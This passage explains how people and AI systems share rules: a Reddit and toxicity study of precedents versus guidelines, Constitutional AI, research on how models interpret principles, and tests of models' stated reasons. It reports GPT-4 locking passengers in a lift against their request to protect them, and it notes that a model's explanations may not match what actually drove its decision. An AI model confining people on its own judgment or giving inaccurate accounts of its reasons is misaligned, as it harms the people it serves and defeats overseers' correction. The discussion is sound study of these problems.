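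Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. Members of three communities on Reddit, a discussion site, decided whether comments should stay up, and two groups of social media users rated how toxic posts were. Each person or model either consulted written guidelines or went through 15 precedents, which were earlier cases. Chen and Zhang compared the decisions with those on record for that community or group. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

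| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen abuse but not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, people who had been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The precedents may have worked better than the guidelines simply because they contained more information, since earlier decisions reveal habits that nobody has written down. But another result suggests that this is not the full explanation. After marking the precedents, people also gave their own final opinion, which did not have to follow them. In the four groups where precedents helped, these opinions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, although people had just read the same 15 cases. They seem to have been better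 at recognising similar cases than at using them, perhaps because they relied on their own taste for the final opinion.

In the "Am I the Asshole" community, where users ask others to judge their behaviour, the pattern reversed. Free opinions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang speculate that this community tolerates doubtful comments more than the others do. Only 35 Reddit users took part across the three communities, so chance could also explain the reversal.

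Precedents solve some problems for a lender and create others. Ruth's adviser could ask which files the lender had relied on, but the lender could not show Declan's private papers. Following a mistaken decision can also lead to new mistakes. If the income limit changed, some earlier rejections would become misleading precedents, and somebody would have to remove them. And when the first self-employed builder whose orders are coming back applies, the officer has no precedent to follow.

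### Principles that different readers apply

AI companies also use plain-language rules to shape how their models behave. In *Constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced, developers write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow them. The model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgements become training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result depends on both what the principles say and how the model interprets them. A model that takes "minimize harm" to cover only physical injury will choose different answers from one that includes distress or damage to a reputation.

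The researchers' main example uses the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The laws forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, and require it to obey orders that do not conflict with this. The researchers asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under these laws. An earlier passenger told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, and released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. The laws do not specify whether confinement counts as harm, so they can be read as supporting GPT-4's decision, because it prevented infection, or as counting against it.

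He and colleagues trace such problems to two sources. Sometimes the drafting is at fault, as with a principle that the model should choose the "most worthwhile" response. When about 1,000 American adults helped to propose principles for a model, one proposal was that it should accept all races and sexual orientations, and another was that it should be trained without the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. In other cases the drafting is careful, but a new situation raises a question that the wording does not settle, as happens with "intends to occupy" in the Irish mortgage rules.

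Legal systems have ways of limiting the problems that unclear laws cause. Agencies turn vague laws into detailed regulations, higher courts correct lower ones, and some laws take priority over others. He and colleagues copied two such methods. In the first, a program rewrites a rule when a panel of models gives conflicting answers about what complies with it. The second adds instructions on how to interpret the rule, as courts have conventions for reading statutes. They tested both on 5,000 situations from real conversations with chatbots.

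They measured disagreement as *entropy*. If a share p of the panel thinks that an answer complies with the rule, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The measure of disagreement is 0 when all readers agree, 0.47 when nine out of ten agree, and 1 when the panel splits evenly. Both devices lowered it significantly.

Readers can agree on what an instruction means and still misunderstand its author. A program could get every model to apply the officer's exception the same way by changing "about to recover" to "has a letter from an employer", but every model would then reject the self-employed builder. The author therefore has to approve each revision, preferably after seeing which cases it affects.

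Vagueness is also sometimes deliberate. He et al. note that a broad standard can adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and that legislators who disagree about details can sometimes still pass a loosely worded law. A firm rule is easier to apply consistently but harder to adjust. In their view, whether a broad standard is worth the risk depends on whether some institution can catch misreadings, and they argue that AI training lacks anything like a court of appeal.

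Before relying on the officer's sentence, a lender could give it and 100 old files to several models and several officers. If nearly all the disagreements concern self-employed applicants, the officer knows to settle that case next. It would be more worrying if the models agreed with each other on some files but the officers decided those files differently. The officers may be using a criterion that the sentence leaves out, or may remember something about the applicant that isn't in the file.

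### Checking the machine's explanations

To correct a model, an officer has to know why it went wrong. If the model rejects Ruth and its stated reason is her reduced hours, the officer will add a line to the instructions about people who return to full-time work. If it actually rejected her because of her postcode, the new line won't fix the error, and the officer may conclude that the model cannot follow instructions. Rule sharing therefore needs accurate reports from the machine as well as from the person.

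An OR-of-ANDs rule explains each decision automatically, because the condition that triggered the decision is also the explanation. With plain-language instructions, the model generates the explanation as separate text, which may not match whatever produced the decision. Both the email system and the comment filter gave users reasons for individual decisions, and users generally found the systems easy to understand. But an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong, like some of the plausible-sounding reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave.

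Policy capturing can test a model's stated reasons in the same way as a person's. The lender would invent applicants who differ in their deposits, letters, hours and postcodes. A model can work through thousands of these files, whereas an officer would tire after a few hundred. The lender should run each file several times, because a model may give a different answer each time. It should also vary features that nobody expects to matter, such as the order of the documents, since neither the officer nor the model is likely to mention them.
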